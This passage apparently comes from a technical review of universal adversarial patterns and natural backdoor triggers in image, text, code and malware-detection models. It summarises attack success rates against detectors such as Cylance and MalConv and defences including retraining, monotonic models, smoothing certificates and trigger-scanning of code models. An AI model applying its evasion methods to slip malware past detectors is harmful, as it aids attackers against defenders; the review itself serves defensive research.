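| Six image networks (Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues) | A faint overlay | Full access | 50,000 photographs | 77.8–93.7% | Boundary directions that many images share |
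| Three sentence-pair models (Wallace and colleagues) | One word | Full access to two of the models | Entailment pairs from SNLI | Accuracy down 88.7–90.3 points | Words linked to labels in the dataset |
| CylancePROTECT (Skylight Cyber) | Material from a benign program | A copy of the product | 384 malicious files | About 84%; 88.5% with a larger dose | Too much weight on benign features |
| DREBIN, Android (Labaca-Castro and colleagues) | A piece of benign code | Full access | Malware not used in the search | 98% | Malware seldom has the most benign features |
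| 15 models of compiled code (Zhang and colleagues) | Three instructions, or a few bytes | Full access | Functions the model had got right | 68.3–99.6% | Compiler habits that skew the training data |
| DeepDi (Bundt and colleagues) | A short byte sequence after each function | Outputs only | Programs from 53 packages | Median F1 score well below 25% | Reliance on the form of code |
| Three defect detectors (Chen and colleagues) | A variable name | Full access | Test set of 2,732 functions | 2.8–73.8% | Bias in the training data |
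| Four detectors using language models (Wu and Nita-Rotaru) | A nearly fixed comment | The flaw and its location | 438 correct detections | 8.9% | Trust in claims the detector can't check |

These rates can't be ranked because the studies counted different things. Results also varied widely within studies, so a good explanation has to account for failures as well as successes.

Most of the explanations come down to three ideas. The decision boundary may run the same way near many inputs, skewed training data may teach a model shortcut features, or a model may let added material outweigh what is already there. (False comments are a partial exception, since a language model can treat them as information about the code.)

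In a linear malware detector, the three explanations describe the same mechanism. Skewed training data gives some features strongly benign weights, those weights form a direction shared across programs, and enough benign features together outweigh the malicious ones. The 98% result on DREBIN therefore doesn't support one explanation over the others. They differ only in models where a feature's effect depends on its context.

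### Shared directions

The geometric explanation doesn't require any fault in the training data. Suppose a linear model gives each label c the score w_c · x, where x is the input and w_c is that label's list of weights. Adding a fixed change v raises the score of a target label t, relative to the current label y, by

(w_t − w_y) · v

The input x doesn't appear in this expression, so the gain is the same for every input labelled y. The change succeeds when the gain exceeds the current label's lead over the target and no other label overtakes both. Deep networks aren't linear, but the effect is similar when the decision boundary runs or bends the same way near many inputs.

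On this account, a pattern should transfer between models whose boundaries share directions, but the theory gives no way to tell which models those are. Retraining on rebalanced data should change which patterns work but not eliminate them, since even a linear classifier trained on perfectly balanced data has a shared direction. Some target labels should also be easier to reach than others. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected that the few labels their untargeted overlays most often produced occupy large regions of the space of images, but they didn't measure those regions.

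The evidence from images is good, because random combinations of the shared directions were much better at fooling classifiers than ordinary noise. The evidence from programs is weaker. The closest equivalent is Labaca-Castro and colleagues' finding that tailored and universal attacks mostly added the same features, but their detectors were linear, so one would expect this overlap anyway. A stronger test would be to calculate the smallest change that lets each of many programs evade a neural detector, then check whether a few directions account for most of those changes.

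### Shortcut features

If shortcut features are the cause, the training data determines which patterns work. Triggers should transfer between models trained on the same data, or on data from the same source, even when the models differ in design. Targeted attacks should succeed most often for labels with strongly associated features. Retraining on data in which a feature is equally common under every label should disable the trigger that relies on it.

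Researchers have tested the prediction about labels most thoroughly. The success of Zhang and colleagues' triggers roughly matched how much more often their instructions occurred under the target label than under other labels. Wallace and colleagues, and later Yefet and colleagues, found effective words or names by counting them in the training data, without using the model to search for them.

The transfer results also mostly fit the explanation that these patterns come from the training data. A trigger found on XDA worked on DeepDi, which has a different design but also learned from compiled code. Chen and colleagues got better transfer between different designs trained on one dataset than between copies of one design trained on different programming languages. But searching for triggers worked far less well on CodeT5 than on UniXcoder, though both were trained on the same functions, so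 the data can't be the whole explanation.

None of the studies in the table tested the rebalancing prediction directly. Bundt and colleagues came closest when they retrained XDA, but teaching a model to ignore a known trigger should weaken that trigger under any of the three explanations. A test on balanced data would need to try the old trigger and search for new ones. If the old trigger failed and the search found nothing as strong, shortcut features would be the best explanation. An equally strong new trigger would suggest one of the other explanations or another shortcut.

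An experiment on images suggests a limit to the shortcut explanation. Park and colleagues trained networks on images whose labels matched only a change added to them. Accuracy on ordinary images fell as each change had to work on more images, from 74.5% for changes tailored to one image to 57.4% for eight, 34.3% for 16 and 21.8% for 32. Guessing would give about 10%.

A pattern that must work on many images seems to keep few of the features that distinguish real categories. Building each pattern for images from a single category made little difference (23.9%, compared with 23.2% for images from all categories). Program triggers may keep more of these features. For example, the copying instruction that misled EKLAVYA is good evidence of an integer argument in ordinary compiled code.

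### Added material that outweighs the rest

The last explanation is how models combine evidence. Cylance's product let benign features cancel malicious ones, MalConv keeps only the strongest responses across a file, and DeepDi classifies an instruction using a few neighbouring ones. In each case, an attacker can change the output while leaving the original content in place.

Transfer between two models should then depend on whether they combine evidence in similar ways and whether the added material counts towards the same label in both. Rebalancing the data might change which material works, but an attacker could still succeed with anything that counts strongly towards the desired label. Targeted errors should be easiest to cause for broad labels such as "benign" or "integer", which have plenty of typical material, and hardest when the answer depends on the whole input.

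Adding more material should also help, as it did with Zhang and colleagues' longer triggers. But the geometric explanation predicts this too, because a larger change can cross a wider margin.

The 2026 tests on commercial antivirus products are more informative. Adding benign content to a program seldom helped it evade those products, which is what we would expect if most of their verdicts depend on a few specific bytes that the addition leaves in place.

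The amount of added code alone is a poor explanation for why a pattern works. With three-instruction triggers, Zhang and colleagues' edits to functions for Trex averaged 5.2% of the original length and succeeded 89.9% of the time, while their edits for StateFormer averaged 35.2% and succeeded 77.5% of the time. The two models do different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but randomly chosen instructions also did badly in the same study. A small addition can decide the answer by outweighing the rest of the function, but that doesn't explain why the model gives that particular addition so much weight. A plausible reason is that the model has learned to rely on shortcut features.

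### Natural triggers in images and text

The broadest search for natural triggers covered image and text models rather than code models. *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, first released in 2022 and published in 2024) examined 40 image models and 14 text models, all trained normally on clean data. It found 315 triggers, with at least one in every model.

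They used 20 known kinds of planted backdoor as a guide. For each kind of image backdoor, they kept the form of the change, searched for a version no larger than the planted one, and measured the share of test images that received the target label. The averages below cover 20 models that sort small images into ten categories, using the best target tried on each model.

Most kinds of planted backdoor had a natural counterpart. Small patches succeeded 88.3% of the time, and "invisible" triggers, which make faint changes to the whole image, succeeded 95.5% of the time. "Composite" triggers, which replace part of each picture with part of another, reached 99.95%. Tao and colleagues weren't surprised by that rate, since half an image from another category is likely to change the answer. The added material clearly outweighs the original in this case, but a person might also change their answer.

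The main exception was WaNet, a backdoor that slightly warps the lines in a picture. Its natural versions succeeded only 31.5% of the time on average, and the researchers concluded that WaNet has no natural counterpart because such warping doesn't occur in the real world. This fits the shortcut explanation, since a model can't learn to associate a label with something that isn't in its training data. But they also found a pattern of fine ripples that succeeded 89.4% of the time, and such ripples don't seem an obvious feature of ordinary photographs either.

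Some of these triggers are not universal patterns in the strict sense, because "dynamic" and "input-aware" backdoors use a fixed function to calculate a different change for each image. Their natural versions succeeded 83.6% and 57.7% of the time, respectively. Patches and text triggers are closer to the triggers in programs. The text triggers needed no more than ten words on any of the 14 models, and adding a single word changed one film-review model's prediction 84.8% of the time.

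Tao and colleagues attribute these triggers mainly to the composition of the training data, and less to model design and training settings. They trained three models on different random selections of 80% of one dataset, and triggers found on one model succeeded 81% to 96% of the time on the others. This shows that the triggers don't depend on one particular model, but it is weak evidence that the data causes them. Any two of the selections share most of their images, and random selection preserves whatever biases the full dataset has. The experiment did not include models trained on a different dataset.

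They also compared two model designs, ResNet-50, an older image network, and a vision transformer, a newer one. Triggers found on ResNet-50 looked like random pixels and rarely worked on the transformer. A trigger found on the transformer contained recognisable features of the target category and succeeded 80.4% of the time on the transformer and 72.4% on ResNet-50. Triggers that resemble the target may therefore transfer well between designs, while others may exploit quirks of one design. That could explain why some program triggers transfer much better than others.

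Training with smaller batches (groups of examples processed together) lowered the triggers' success rate by about 20 percentage points, but they still worked roughly half the time or more. Chen and colleagues found that success varied less when they changed a code model's settings.

### Natural triggers and universal perturbations

Researchers disagree about whether natural triggers are a kind of universal perturbation. Zhang and colleagues consider the two similar in nature. They chose the name "natural backdoor" partly "to raise the alert level", by analogy with vulnerabilities in ordinary software.

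Chen and colleagues hold that the two differ in origin and meaning, because only a natural trigger has to come from real data. Tao and colleagues make a third distinction, defining universal perturbations as untargeted changes with a limit on how much each pixel may change. That definition is narrower than common usage, since Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tested a limit on the perturbation's total size, and Park and colleagues studied targeted universal perturbations.

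The way researchers find triggers doesn't support a sharp distinction. Chen and colleagues look for the trigger t that minimises

E[L(f(x ⊕ t), y*)]

Here ⊕ inserts the trigger into an input x, y* is the target label, and the loss L is small when the model f gives that label. E denotes the average over sample inputs. Park and colleagues minimise essentially the same expression to find universal overlays, with ordinary addition in place of ⊕. Zhang and colleagues also find their triggers by optimisation. The methods differ in the changes they permit, which are small pixel changes for images and legal names or valid instructions for programs.

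Chen and colleagues reply that their search only reveals what the model already learned and doesn't create a vulnerability. The same is true of image overlays, because searching for one doesn't change the network. Some universal perturbations also contain recognisable pieces of the target category, so they aren't all meaningless.

A better test is whether the trigger occurs in ordinary training data and is linked to the target label there. The published triggers vary in how well they meet that standard. One of Chen and colleagues' examples is a common variable name, while another joins two fragments that each appear in at most 0.05% of the Python functions in the dataset. They also found thousands of files on GitHub that contain all the fragments of a trigger, but fragments scattered through a file aren't the same as one name. Zhang and colleagues drew instructions from a dictionary of 119,640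 entries taken from real programs, so each instruction is natural, though a particular combination of three may not be.

Calling a trigger natural is therefore a claim about why it works, and that claim needs evidence in each case. The cause matters for defence, because better training data should help more if the trigger works through a skewed association in the original training data.

### Where one pattern stops working

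As in the toy classifier, a program can still be caught despite the pattern because its score starts too far from the threshold or because the pattern moves the score too little. Cylance still caught some files because the pattern moved their scores too little, since the average rise would have carried any file past zero. The success rate alone doesn't show which problem stopped the attack.

Restricting the permitted edits also weakens a universal pattern, probably more than it weakens a tailored attack, because a universal pattern's edits must be safe in every program, not just the one being attacked. On Windows programs, the best fixed chain of edits to real files did far worse than fixed changes to features alone, which shows how severe this restriction can be.

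Attacks succeed less often when the target is specific, such as one chosen function, than when it is a broad label. Tao and colleagues found that, on large image models, triggers for moving images from one category to another generally did worse than triggers for moving every image to a target category. This seems odd, because a trigger that moves nearly all images should also move most of those in a typical category. Tao and colleagues suggest that some models had learned more robust features for the category pairs tested.

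Patterns also work less well on models trained on different data, as Chen and colleagues' triggers usually did when moved from Python to Java. A defender can make such transfer harder by varying which models answer. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (2023) tested such defences with sets of changes that had worked on more than one malicious program. Most of the defences resisted them, although DeepMTD and MTDeep did noticeably worse. The researchers picked these sets after running a different attack instead of searching for the best universal pattern, so a purpose-built pattern might have done better.

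## Hardening the model

Varying which model classifies a program leaves each model as easy to fool as before. A developer can also change the model itself, most simply by training it on altered programs.

### Retraining on universal patterns

Labaca-Castro and colleagues adapted adversarial training to universal patterns:

1. Search for the chain of edits that gets the most malware past the current detector.
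2. Apply that chain to malware in the training data, and keep the label "malicious".
3. Train on the altered programs, then go back to step 1.
4. When training is over, run a new search against the finished detector.

Without step 4, a detector that had merely learned to recognise the old patterns would look robust.

For Android, the researchers ran a new search for every small batch of training apps during the last few passes through the data. They compared this with changing features directly, which takes less computation because it doesn't involve building programs. Every detector in the table flags 1% of benign apps as malware. Evasion is the share of previously detected malware that then got past the detector.

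| Detector and training | Unaltered malware detected | Evasion, one edit | Four edits | Ten edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ordinary | 85.5% | 98.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Linear, program edits | 76.1% | 17.4% | 35.1% | 82.6% |
| Neural, ordinary | 90.0% | 78.8% | 97.3% | 99.5% |
| Neural, 20 features changed in half the malware | 87.2% | 46.9% | 75.3% | 89.2% |
| Neural, 40 features changed in half the malware | 87.7% | 18.4% | 38.0% | 66.6% |
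| Neural, 40 features changed in all the malware | 34.7% | 3.6% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Neural, program edits | 87.2% | 1.7% | 9.3% | 20.4% |

Hardening the neural network with program edits cut its evasion rate under ten-edit attacks from 99.5% to about 20%, and lowered detection of unaltered malware by less than three percentage points. These figures are for five passes. Three passes worked equally well, but a single pass left evasion at 53.5%.

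Retraining had helped image networks much less. One likely reason is that the image researchers trained on a fixed pool of overlays, while the Android detector was trained on a new pattern in every batch. The Android attacker also had only 1,395 pieces of benign code to draw on, and the defender trained on the same pieces.

After hardening, the linear detector's evasion rate was still above 80% at ten edits, and its detection rate had fallen by more than nine points. A linear model can only reduce the weight of a benign feature across all apps, including ordinary ones where the feature is good evidence that the app is benign. A neural network can learn to discount the feature when it appears alongside malicious ones.

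Windows needed a different procedure because altered programs take longer to build there and the detector, a collection of decision trees, doesn't train in batches. Labaca-Castro and colleagues measured how often their edits changed each feature, then made artificial training examples by changing features at random with those probabilities. This method ignores any links between features, but it still worked. Before retraining, the best four-edit chains evaded the detector 34.1% of the time at one detection threshold and 20.3% at the other. After retraining, evasion was at most 2.6% at any chain length reported. Detection of unaltered malware fell from 92.1% to 83.6% at one threshold and from 93.0% to 85.3% at the other, so the retrained detector missed about twice as much of it.

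Whether that is a good trade depends on how many attackers use the pattern. As a rough calculation from these rates, the hardened Android network catches more malware overall once about 4% of malicious apps carry a ten-edit pattern. On Windows, where the attack was weaker and the cost of retraining higher, the break-even point is somewhere between a quarter and a half of all malware. (This assumes that false alarms stay the same, which the Windows results don't establish.)

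### Program edits as training material

Most of the feature-space training lowered detection about as much as training on program edits did, and gave much less protection. Labaca-Castro and colleagues argue that feature-space training wastes effort on combinations of features that no working program could have, whereas training on program edits concentrates on the weaknesses an attacker can exploit.

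The number of features changed probably contributed too. The most effective single edits changed 18.5 features on average, so a chain of ten could change far more than the 40 features allowed in the feature-space training. The test would have been fairer if that training had allowed as many feature changes as the real chains made.

The exception in the table is the network whose malicious training examples all had up to 40 changed features. Only 3.6% of the malware it detected could evade it after the attack, but it missed most malware even without an attack. Out of 1,000 malicious apps, it would catch 347, or about 335 after the attack. The network trained on program edits would catch 872, and 694 after ten-edit chains, which is still about twice as many.

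Neither method protects against edits that nobody thought to list. The final search in step 4 was new, but it drew on the same pieces of code as the training, so the 20% applies only to new combinations of known edits. Labaca-Castro and colleagues say they can't guarantee robustness against other edits. *Mal2GCN* (2021) reports that one group trained malware detectors against four attack methods and found that each detector resisted the method it had trained on, but that later studies got past adversarially trained detectors with new methods. Bundt and colleagues likewise found new byte sequences that worked on their retrained model. Retraining does force the attacker to find a new set of edits, which may be hard to find on Windows.

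### Models in which additions only raise suspicion

A developer can forbid negative weights in a detector instead of retraining it to discount benign features. This makes the classifier monotonic, meaning that increasing a feature can never lower the maliciousness score.

Incer and colleagues proposed a malware detector of this kind in 2018. As Huang, Marchant and colleagues describe it in *RS-Del* (2023), the design combined hand-made yes-or-no features with a classifier whose score could only rise as selected features increased. In the same year, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, applied the idea to detectors that read raw bytes. In its simplest form, their detector flags a program with features x when

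w · x ≥ |b|, where no weight in w is negative

The constant b sets the threshold. Benign features help determine that threshold during training, but their weights end up at zero.

In the toy classifier, the attacker got four of five malicious programs past the detector by adding three benign features, each with a weight of −1. If those weights are zero, the additions change nothing, and the detector still flags all five. However, a benign program with suspicious features totaling 1.5 and two of the benign features would then score 1.5 instead of −0.5, causing a false alarm. The developer can raise the threshold above 1.5 to let it through, but then the detector misses the two malicious programs that score 0.5 and 1.2.

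Fleshman and colleagues found the same trade-off in real detectors. They trained on two million files and tested two designs, MalConv and a linear model that checked for particular six-byte sequences. The attacker knew everything about each model and could add unlimited unused material to a file.

| Detector | Accuracy without attack | Malware detected without attack | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
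| MalConv | 94.1% | 97.2% | 95.4% |
| MalConv, non-negative | 89.4% | 88.8% | 0.6% |
| Byte sequences | 95.5% | 98.7% | 100% |
| Byte sequences, non-negative | 91.1% | 88.5% | 0% |

The attack on the byte-sequence model was in effect a universal pattern, since the same 41 benign sequences were enough for every file. Constraining the model's weights to be non-negative stopped the attack completely but lowered detection by eight to ten points. Retraining lowered it by about as much on Windows and considerably less on Android. The loss from the constraint also varies with the data. On two collections of email, it lowered a spam filter's accuracy from 99.7% to 93.6% and from 96.5% to 82.6%.

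In theory, no file should have evaded the non-negative MalConv, but 0.6% did because of a flaw in how the model handles short files. MalConv fills these up with a special padding value, and because malware in the training data tended to be smaller, the model had learned to count padding as weak evidence of malice. Adding material to a small file displaced some of the padding and so removed some of that evidence. Random bytes worked just as well as carefully chosen ones. Fleshman and colleagues suggest a simple fix: giving the padding no influence. *Mal2GCN* reports that later studies still evaded non-negative MalConv by appending material, so padding may not have been the only weakness.

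Kouzemtchenko (2018), in *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, tried to recover the lost accuracy by starting from a fully restricted network and then relaxing the restrictions, which also gives up the absolute protection. Fleshman and colleagues instead suggest keeping two models and switching to the restricted one during an attack. This requires recognising the attack, and they propose using the restricted model's confidence, which dropped when they attacked it.

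### Conditions of the guarantee

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, prove that the guarantee needs monotonic features as well as a monotonic model, meaning that none of the attacker's edits can lower any feature's value. If both conditions hold, no number of those edits can turn a "malicious" verdict into a "benign" one.

Many common features fail the second condition. For example, an attacker can lower the proportion of a given character in a program's readable text by adding more text, but cannot lower the count of readable strings that way. Gimenez and colleagues therefore hand-picked 40 features that are hard to reduce without the source code, such as the number of sections in a file. They compared these with the EMBER features, which include many proportions. Detection quality in the table is the chance that a model ranks a random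 malicious program above a random benign one, so guessing would give 50%. Resistance is the share of 200 detected malicious programs that none of eight automated attacks could get past the model.

| Model | Quality, 40 features | Resistance, 40 features | Quality, EMBER | Resistance, EMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 89.9% | 100% | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotonic neural network | 69.0% | 100% | 87.4% | 71.5% |
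| Decision trees (boosted) | 92.3% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Monotonic decision trees (boosted) | 76.2% | 100% | 92.7% | 73.5% |

With EMBER features, the monotonic models were slightly easier to evade than the ordinary ones, so the restriction reduced accuracy without making evasion harder. With the 40 features, the monotonic models were never evaded, but the ordinary ones rarely were either. Most of the practical benefit seems to have come from the choice of features, which gives some support to Cylance's decision to remove the ones that were easiest to tamper with. However, the ordinary models have no proof of robustness, and each attack was limited to 60 seconds.

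Gimenez and colleagues also tried to find suitable features automatically, by examining 1,033 altered programs and keeping only the features that no attack had lowered. Monotonic decision trees using these features reached 86.7% quality and resisted every attack. A more flexible version learns to combine features. For example, if an attacker can swap one system function for an equivalent one, the model can count the two together so that the swap changes nothing. This version reached 93.0% quality and resisted 96.0% of the time. Both versions require examples of the attacker's edits in advance, a weakness they share with adversarial training.

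Even a sound monotonic detector is protected only against additions. An attacker can still lower the score by removing or rewriting suspicious content, and malware writers have the source code they need to do this. Compression, which worked so well in the 2021 tests on Windows, also rewrites content, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. Fleshman and colleagues leave compressed malware to tools that run the program and monitor its behavior.

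The restriction also protects only against attackers who disguise malware as harmless. An attacker can still get a harmless program flagged by adding suspicious material, which a monotonic model cannot offset. The method also doesn't carry over well to models with many labels, such as those that predict function names. Fleshman and colleagues point out that an attacker there can add evidence for a wrong label without reducing the evidence for the right one. Their version for image networks gave some protection against confident errors, but stronger attacks defeated it.

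### Certificates for small changes of any kind

Randomised smoothing offers a guarantee against every kind of edit, including removal and rewriting, but only up to a certain size. The detector makes many random variants of a file, classifies each one and takes a vote.

Huang and colleagues make the variants by deleting bytes, each with the same probability p. Suppose that an attacker replaces r bytes. In a share pʳ of the variants, all r of those bytes are gone, and what remains is exactly what would have remained without the attack. If a share μ of the variants originally voted for "malicious", at least μ − 1 + pʳ of them still do. The verdict therefore can't change as long as

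pʳ ≥ 3/2 − μ

The same limit holds for any mixture of replaced, inserted and deleted bytes. With p at 99.5%, a unanimous vote guarantees that the verdict will withstand changes to up to 138 bytes, and a 90% vote guarantees this for up to 101 bytes. The detector estimates μ from a sample of variants, so each certificate holds with 95% confidence.

On one dataset, MalConv's accuracy fell only from 98.9% to 96.5% after the researchers trained it to classify files with 99.5% of their content missing. For 91% of the test files, the verdict was both correct and certified against changes of up to 128 bytes. No pattern that small, universal or tailored, could therefore make the detector err on more than about 9% of those files. The researchers raised the median certificate for the "malicious" label to as much as 582 bytes, with no loss of accuracy, by shifting the voting threshold to favour that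 label.

Results were worse on a second dataset, a sample of files submitted to VirusTotal. Deleting 97% of the bytes lowered accuracy from 98.9% to 92.1% and gave a median certificate of only 22 bytes. Deleting 99% raised the median certificate to 68 bytes but lowered accuracy to 86.9%.

Voting is also slow, because each file needs about 5,000 classifications. Certifying the second test set took 500 hours, or about a minute per file. Without smoothing, the whole set took four minutes. The code wasn't optimised, so a product could be faster, but probably not fast enough to check every file on a customer's computer.

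The main limitation is the size of the changes the certificate covers. A change of 128 bytes isn't trivial, since when Huang and colleagues ran a widely used set of malware signatures, 83% of the matches were triggered by fewer bytes than that. But several published attacks change tens of kilobytes, and one changes megabytes. If an attacker inserts 10,000 bytes, random deletion has about a 1 in 10²² chance of removing them all, so the certificate is useless against an attack like the one on Cylance. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) makes the same objection.

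Smoothing can still help against changes larger than the certified size, but without a guarantee. In tests with six published attacks, most of which went well beyond that size, the smoothed detector had the lowest evasion rate for four. For one attack that previously had no known defence, the evasion rate fell by 20 percentage points.

### Certificates from 2025 and 2026

Longer inputs can lose a larger share of their content before a model fails, so a single deletion rate doesn't suit every file. In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) let the rate depend on length. This raised the average certified size by more than 50% and lowered accuracy by at most two points compared with earlier certified methods. They tested it on reviews, news and email, not programs. Program files vary widely in length, so the method might suit them, but a gain of that size would still leave the certified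 size far below that of the larger attacks.

*Towards Certified Malware Detection* applies smoothing to the 2,381 EMBER features instead of bytes. The detector makes 50 copies of a program's features, sets some groups of features to zero in each, adds random noise to a few others, and takes a vote. Accuracy rose from 99.75% to 99.81%. On automatically rewritten malware with noise added to 40% of the feature groups, the smoothed detector caught 99.60%, compared with 84.14% for the ordinary one. The test favoured the smoothed detector because it had trained on the same kind of noise. Random noise is also easier to withstand than changes chosen by an attacker.

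The certificate is harder to accept. It is a distance in feature space, R = σΦ⁻¹(p), where σ is the strength of the noise, p is a cautious estimate of the winning share of the vote, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution. In the paper's example, 90 votes out of 100 give a radius of about 0.23. This radius can't be converted into a number of edits, since one edit to a file can change many features by large amounts. The formula also assumes random noise on the whole input, as the general form in *Position* (2025) shows. The 2026 detector adds noise to only a tenth of the features it keeps, so the guarantee is doubtful as stated.

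*Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies smoothing to the names in source code. The method makes many copies of a function, randomly misspells about 90% of the variable and function names in each copy, and takes a vote among the model's answers. The code still compiles because the method changes each name consistently. The model needs no retraining. In defect detection, the average success rate of attacks that rename variables fell from 42.43% to 9.74%, while accuracy fell by only 0.29%.

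The average certificate covers changes to just 1.63 names, but a certificate of one name would be enough to rule out Chen and colleagues' universal triggers, which replace only one name per function. The average doesn't show how many functions have a certificate that large, and Han and colleagues' own example of an attack changes two names. The certificate also covers only renaming, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who inserts unused code or a misleading comment.

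## Screening programs and searching models for triggers

A defender can also leave the model as it is and inspect programs before they reach it. Universal patterns are easier to catch this way than changes tailored to each program, because the attacker puts the same material into every program, and anyone who identifies it in one file can search for it in the others.

A defender who learns to recognize a universal pattern can also cancel the effort saved by reusing it. In the invented example from the start, a universal pattern took as much total effort as tailored attacks when used on 25 programs. If the defender starts blocking it before the attacker reaches that number, tailoring each change would have taken less effort. The attacker can look for a replacement, and how much effort that takes depends on the model. Against Cylance's product it probably took little, since material from other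 benign programs worked just as well.

### Signatures and standard forms

The simplest screen is a signature for the pattern itself, which is one reason to follow CERT/CC's advice and keep signatures alongside machine learning. A signature works best when the pattern is rare in ordinary software, but natural triggers often aren't. A rule against one of the variable names that Chen and colleagues found for code search would flag about one ordinary function in 27. A rule against their five-word trigger for defect detection would cause hardly any false alarms, because programmers are unlikely to write that name.

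Normalisation rewrites every program into a standard form, so that differences with no effect on behaviour never reach the model. For example, it can replace constants with placeholders or put displaced instructions back in order. In source code, replacing every variable and function name with a neutral placeholder would remove any trigger that consists of a name.

The loss in performance from this defence would depend on the task. Random names barely changed the F1 scores of defect detectors in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, so those detectors might lose little, although the experiment didn't test this defence. Code search and summarisation would probably lose much more, because a name is often the best evidence of what a function is for.

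### Removing code that never runs

If a trigger sits in code that never executes, a defender can delete that code first. Zhang and colleagues tested two ways of finding it.

In the first, they put triggers for 12 models into a standard set of benchmark programs, ran the programs on their supplied inputs, and recorded which instructions executed. Deleting the instructions that did not execute would remove every trigger hidden behind a condition that never holds, but few of PELICAN's triggers, which are part of the working code. At least 87.12% of the trigger instructions ran for every model, and the average was 94.14%.

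These percentages count instructions, so they don't measure how often the models would still err on the cleaned programs. The trigger instructions that didn't run were probably in parts of the programs that the inputs never reached, in which case cleaning would also delete the surrounding code. That could be a serious loss with malware, because a routine that waits for a certain date or a remote command won't run during a short test and may be the one the analyst most needs to read.

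The method also needs suitable inputs. Zhang and colleagues had none for the test programs supplied by the models' developers, so they used benchmark programs. An analyst with an unknown file often lacks suitable inputs too.

Their second method, a simple detector that looks for conditions that never hold, found 54.84% of them. (Zhang and colleagues write in their introduction that all triggers hidden in this way are detected, which fits only the first method.) Hidden triggers had succeeded on about 78% of functions, so if the detector removed effective and ineffective triggers at the same 54.84% rate, the success rate would still be about 35%. Zhang and colleagues expect more advanced detectors to do better but didn't test any.

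Neither method deals with data stored in a program, such as the blocks that Kreuk and colleagues inserted to fool MalConv. A program can read data without executing it, so a cleaner can't safely delete everything that doesn't run.

### Looking for suspicious inputs

A defender who doesn't know the pattern can look for its side effects. STRIP, a method for image models, blends each incoming picture with many clean ones and checks how much the model's answer varies. A planted trigger tends to keep the answer the same across blends, so low variation suggests that the picture contains one.

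Tao and colleagues tested STRIP on natural triggers in 20 image models, using a small patch that worked on pictures of any category and a threshold that rejected 1% of clean pictures. On 16 of the models, STRIP missed at least 20% of the altered pictures. The researchers explain that a natural trigger uses features the model has learned from ordinary pictures, so it mixes with the same kind of features in the clean ones. Natural triggers in programs often consist of common instructions or names, so they may be hard to detect for the same reason.

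### Searching the model before release

Screening inputs also can't establish whether a model has a weakness. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding*, point out that such methods have nothing to detect until an altered input arrives. With trigger inversion, an auditor can search the model for triggers before anyone uses it, using a small set of clean examples.

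EliBadCode was built to detect planted backdoors. For each label, it searches for a short name that pushes clean functions towards that label. If an attacker has planted a backdoor, one label should be much easier to reach than the others, which reveals the backdoor. Restricting the search to legal names keeps it manageable, because CodeBERT's full vocabulary of 50,265 tokens allows more than 2.5 billion two-token combinations.

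EliBadCode then retrains the model to forget the trigger, a step called unlearning. For a trigger t and target label y*, it adjusts the model f to minimise

E[L(f(x), y)] − E[L(f(x ⊕ t), y*)]

As before, L is small when the model gives the stated label, and ⊕ inserts the trigger. The first term keeps the model accurate on ordinary functions. The second term is subtracted, so training also pushes the model away from the target label when the trigger is present. Adversarial training instead trains the model to give the correct label for the altered function, which has nearly the same effect when there are only two labels.

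Sun and colleagues tested EliBadCode on 27 combinations of attack, task and model. In defect detection, it cut the average success rate of one planted backdoor from 99.76% to 2.64%, and accuracy fell by only 0.01%.

Natural triggers make the audit harder to interpret. A normally trained model may have strong triggers for every label, as UniXcoder did in both directions, in which case no label stands out. The audit can still measure the strength of the triggers it finds, but it can't sort models into safe and unsafe ones.

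An audit that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety, because each search covers only certain kinds of trigger. In the clean models that Tao and colleagues examined, three existing scanners that searched only for small patches found 24, 53 and 65 natural triggers, while the team's broader search found 315. For code, Chen and colleagues searched only for triggers made of names. They explain that current methods can't reliably search for triggers made of loops, indentation or other structure, because most small changes to structure produce code that doesn't compile.

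### Looking for more than one trigger

EliBadCode keeps refining one trigger, so most of the triggers it finds are variations on a single name. Chen and colleagues built ScanNBT to search more widely. When the success rate stops improving, ScanNBT records the best trigger so far, bans its tokens and starts again from a random name.

Among triggers that changed CodeBERT's verdict from "defective" to "safe", the share of distinct tokens was 21% with EliBadCode and 93% with ScanNBT. This comparison favors ScanNBT because it bans earlier tokens, which almost guarantees a high score.

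The triggers were still about as strong as EliBadCode's. Their average success rate was 22.03% in defect detection, compared with 20.86% for EliBadCode's, and 7.39% in summarisation, compared with 6.84%. CodeBERT therefore has several triggers with no tokens in common, and removing one may leave the others intact.

### The 2026 comparison of defences

Before building ScanNBT, Chen and colleagues tested five defences against the natural triggers they had found with EliBadCode. Two filter the training data. Activation clustering groups training examples by the model's internal representations and discards the smaller group, while KillBadCode discards examples containing tokens that make the code look less natural. DeCE changes the training to stop the model from fitting a trigger too closely. CodePurify tries to find and replace suspicious tokens in each input. The fifth defence is unlearning.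 The table shows success rates in defect detection, averaged over both directions.

| Defence | What it changes | CodeBERT | CodeT5 | UniXcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 37.7% | 6.4% | 68.1% |
| Activation clustering | Training data | 23.6% | 11.9% | 28.7% |
| KillBadCode | Training data | 43.6% | 4.3% | 62.5% |
| DeCE | Training method | 47.1% | 11.6% | 68.4% |
| CodePurify | Input | 15.4% | 4.6% | 29.1% |
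| Unlearning | Finished model | 1.9% | 5.7% | 1.2% |

Unlearning did far better than the rest on the two vulnerable models. On CodeT5, where the triggers were weak to begin with, KillBadCode and CodePurify did slightly better.

The two filters' inconsistent results make sense, because clean training data contains no poisoned examples to remove. Both filters instead discard ordinary functions, and the effect on a natural trigger depends on which functions they remove.

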